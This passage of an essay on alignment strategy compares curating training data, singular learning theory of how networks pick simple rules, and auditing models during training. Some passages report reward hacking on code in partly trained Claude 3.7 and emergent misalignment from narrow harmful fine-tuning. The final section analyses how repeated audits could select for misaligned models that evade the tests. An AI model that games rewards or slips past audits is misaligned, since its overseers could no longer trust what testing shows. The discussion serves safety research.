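Wang and Murfet trained 100 models on the original data and 100 on each of two altered versions. One version had extra "almost nested" sequences, such as "(())))", which would be correct without its last two brackets. The other had extra "almost equal" sequences, in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets nearly match but the order is wrong. Both rules reject every added sequence.

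| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

When the training data included more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count. The training procedure was unchanged, so the change in the data caused this result. But models trained on the original data also differed from one another, with most counting and some checking the nesting. Earlier work on this task found that the proportion depends on the network's structure, regularization and random starting parameters.

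Results from language models are mixed too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made the models little safer at a similar training loss, though the training runs may not have reached truly different solutions. The models' activations before fine-tuning partly predicted how harmful their answers would be afterwards, with an R² between 0.22 and 0.52. In the identity-bridge experiments, however, changing only the weight decay had a large effect on accuracy.

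How a model learns therefore does not decide the outcome alone. The data mix and the training procedure together settle which rule it learns.

### Shaping data without knowing its effects

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most alignment methods already work by shaping the data distribution, or which examples a model sees and how often. These methods include fine-tuning on selected answers, training on human preferences, and Constitutional AI, in which a model's own judgments, guided by written principles, serve as feedback. This is a broad reading, because some of these methods also change the training objective.

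Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that patterns in the data shape the algorithms and representations that form inside a model, and that this internal structure determines what the model does in new situations. Developers choose the data, but they do not understand the later steps well enough to know what changing the data will do. Two models with different internal structures can perform equally well in training, so the researchers consider ordinary testing insufficient. They want a theory that would tell developers which data to use, and are not asking developers to work less on data.

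### When the simpler solution wins

They draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same behaviour. The theory describes Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for every parameter setting and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts the data. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

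Suppose two regions of parameter space each contain a solution. Apart from smaller terms, each region has

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where:

- F is the region's free energy. The region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F), so a lower F makes it more probable.
- n is the number of training examples.
- L is the average loss per example at the region's best setting.
- λ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the parameters must be set. Halving the permitted excess loss divides the volume of acceptable settings by about 2^λ.

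If λ is 10, halving the permitted excess loss leaves about 1/1,024 of the volume. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many nearby settings work almost as well.

A rough derivation shows where the two terms come from. Fitting n examples with an average loss of L multiplies a setting's probability by e^(−nL). A setting whose average loss is within 1/n of the best adds at most 1 to the total loss, so it remains a good fraction as probable as the best setting. The volume of such settings is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Multiplying this volume by e^(−nL) and taking the negative logarithm gives nL + λ log n.

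If an accurate solution has a loss 0.001 lower per example than a simple solution but a λ larger by 10, it has an advantage of 0.001n from its lower loss and a penalty of 10 log n for its complexity.

| Training examples | Gain from lower loss | Cost of complexity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Simple |
| About 117,000 | 117 | 117 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | Accurate |

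At 10,000 examples, the simple solution wins even though every label is correct and the accurate solution fits the data better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that alignment could fail this way. The intended behaviour may fit thousands of pages of specifications best, while a much simpler rule handles nearly all of them.

### Why rare cases count for so little

The simple solution can make large errors while barely raising the average loss. If it fails on one example in a thousand and each failure adds 1 to that example's loss, the average rises by only 0.001. Over 10,000 examples, the ten failures add 10 to the total loss, far less than the complexity penalty of 92.

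If the failures occur once in a million examples, the difference in L is 0.000001, and the two solutions become equally probable only at about 190 million examples. A training set of that size contains about 190 of the rare cases, compared with 117 at the earlier crossing point. So the number of rare cases matters much more than their share of the data, because the complexity penalty grows only with the logarithm of n.

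This also supports data curation. A developer with 10,000 examples could make the accurate solution more probable by adding about 83 more of the rare cases, if λ stayed the same. But when two rules fit all the data equally well, as in the stars and moons example, the difference in L is zero and only λ matters. More data of the same kind then makes the simpler rule even more probable.

In practice, λ also depends on the data, and Wang and Murfet used this to choose their bracket sequences. They estimated how much each training example raised or lowered λ for the two rules, then generated more sequences like the most influential ones. The "almost nested" sequences raised λ for the nesting rule and left it almost unchanged for counting, as predicted. The "almost equal" sequences were supposed to raise λ for counting but lowered it for both rules. They lowered it much more for nesting, so the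 models still shifted in the intended direction.

### Whether gradient descent behaves the same way

The formula describes Bayesian inference, which weighs every parameter setting at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the two need not reach the same solution. Their argument assumes that a network late in training resembles the posterior for a larger n. They cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to one with a higher estimated λ. The first, simpler solution generalised and the later one memorised, so a preference for low λ can also help.

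Researchers disagree about how closely stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a random sample of the data, matches Bayesian sampling. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) concludes that SGD almost is one. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) derives a limited correspondence. If SGD settles into a stable distribution around a solution, that distribution is a distorted version of the posterior, with more weight on the regions SGD can easily reach.

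Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, sees little reason in advance to expect gradient methods to favour solutions with a low λ, but finds a mechanism that could make them do so. One example is a model with two parameters, x and y, and a loss of x⁴y², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. If training reaches a point where y is zero and x is not, random noise keeps nudging y away from zero, and each time it does, moving x towards zero lowers the loss. As a result, x drifts to zero and then stays close to it. Noisy gradient descent has then moved from a solution where y is zero and λ is 1/2 to one where x is zero and λ is 1/4.

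Larsson's analysis assumes very small steps, equal noise in every direction and a smoother loss than many real networks have. It also does not prove that training follows the predicted path. The correspondence can fail altogether without noise. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that noiseless gradient descent can get stuck in one region where the posterior would not.

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the 2021 study, considers gradient descent similar enough to Bayesian sampling but criticises the theory on other grounds. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse argues that a function with a low λ need not be simple, since one can design a model in which a complicated function has a lower λ than a simple one. Skalse thinks that how the network's structure maps parameters to functions matters most, and that the choice of optimizer usually has a comparatively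 small effect.

Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, replied in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that λ measures a different kind of complexity. He agreed that the theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. He and the critic both expect it to be useful for understanding sudden changes during training. Another commenter thought the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling mattered much more than many people realise, because some networks memorise when a general solution is available.

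The formula gives a plausible reason why a model might settle on a crude rule despite correct data. Developers can't yet use it to predict how many examples a particular language model needs to stop using that rule.

### The case for curation

Tice and colleagues make the most direct case for putting more effort into data. Developers can read a document, search a dataset for a phrase and compare two versions of the dataset, none of which is as easy with a network's parameters. Adding text about well-behaved AI systems requires no change to the architecture or the training algorithm, so the same documents should remain usable if either changes. Developers already choose their training data, so adding this text would extend work they already do.

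Tice and colleagues cite evidence that language models resist later training and tend to revert to what they learned in pre-training. If so, changing the pre-training data may do more than correcting the model afterwards, which is another reason to start early. But testing such changes takes a lot of computing. Each of their base models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and these models are small by current standards.

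People can read training data and still fail to predict its effects, as the OLMo 3 filtering study showed. Another example is the OLMo 3 preference data, a set of about 260,000 pairs that weakened models' refusals. Goodfire notes that the people who built the dataset were trying hard to make the best possible models.

The case for working on data would be stronger if curated data prevented failures that its authors had not thought of. Tice and colleagues have some evidence of this, since their documents also helped on questions they were not written for. The case would be weaker if the benefit disappeared in larger models, or in long tasks where the model has to act rather than choose between two options. Experiments that removed important failures by changing only the optimizer or objective would also favour moving effort to learning dynamics.

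### The case for studying learning dynamics

A theory of learning could predict failures that nobody has anticipated. Curators can add examples only for situations they think of, and testers can check only the behaviour they know how to bring out. If developers could use a theory to work out which simple rules a model is likely to learn from a dataset, they might find the problem before training the model.

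Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare this to the history of steam engines. Engineers improved the engines by trial and error, but as pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents led to government investigations, and running the engines safely came to require thermodynamics. Jesse Hoogland, one of the group, makes the same comparison in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025). The comparison supports the view that theory eventually becomes necessary, but it doesn't show that the theory will be developed before the accidents happen.

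Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give a related reason. Governments will probably have to regulate AI, and it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. They note that theory already helps developers use experiments on small models to choose training settings for large ones. They respond to the objection that the field needs a theory of data instead by saying that it needs both. They also expect a theory that covers large language models to take a long time.

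Wang and Murfet come closest to showing what such a theory could do, but they knew both bracket rules beforehand and measured models that had already learned them. They also demonstrated the method on a language model with 3 million parameters, where they again targeted a circuit they had already identified, one that continues repeated sequences. Giving certain tokens no weight almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them extra weight made it form sooner.

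Researchers could best support this position by publishing a prediction of an unfamiliar failure before training a large model, and doing better than people who had only read the data. If such predictions repeatedly failed, that would suggest the theory cannot yet guide alignment work. Clear evidence that large networks tend to learn different solutions from those with high posterior probability would count against singular learning theory, but not against other ways of studying learning dynamics.

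### The case for testing and oversight

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues for putting the next effort into catching alignment failures and trying again. Bowman thinks researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough, soon enough, to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed.

Developers would audit a model several times during fine-tuning, using many largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the likely cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and change the process. They would keep monitoring the model after release. Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7. It found reward hacking on code when testing partly trained versions, and partly reduced it by changing the fine-tuning.

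Auditing models makes it possible to deal with a failure without fully explaining it, whether the cause is a wrong label, the data mix or the optimizer. Fixing the failure still requires better data or a better training procedure, but audits show where a fix is needed. Bowman wrote in April 2025 that there were essentially no naturally occurring cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught.

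However, repeated testing can select for models that evade the tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that audits pass every aligned model and miss 5 percent of misaligned ones, and that developers retrain until a model passes. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, the model that passes has about a 5 percent chance of being misaligned. If only one attempt in twenty does, the chance is about 49 percent. The same audits therefore give much less assurance when training rarely produces an aligned model, and developers don't know how often it does.

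Bowman acknowledges this problem and expects the approach to become less reliable once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety. Three kinds of evidence should move its supporters:

- a serious failure in a real model that passed a full set of audits
- an exercise in which researchers who know all the audits build a misaligned model that gets through them
- theoretical work that reliably predicts whether a training run will produce an aligned model

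If researchers tried hard to build such a model and failed, that would only weakly support the approach, because there are many possible misaligned models they would not have tried.
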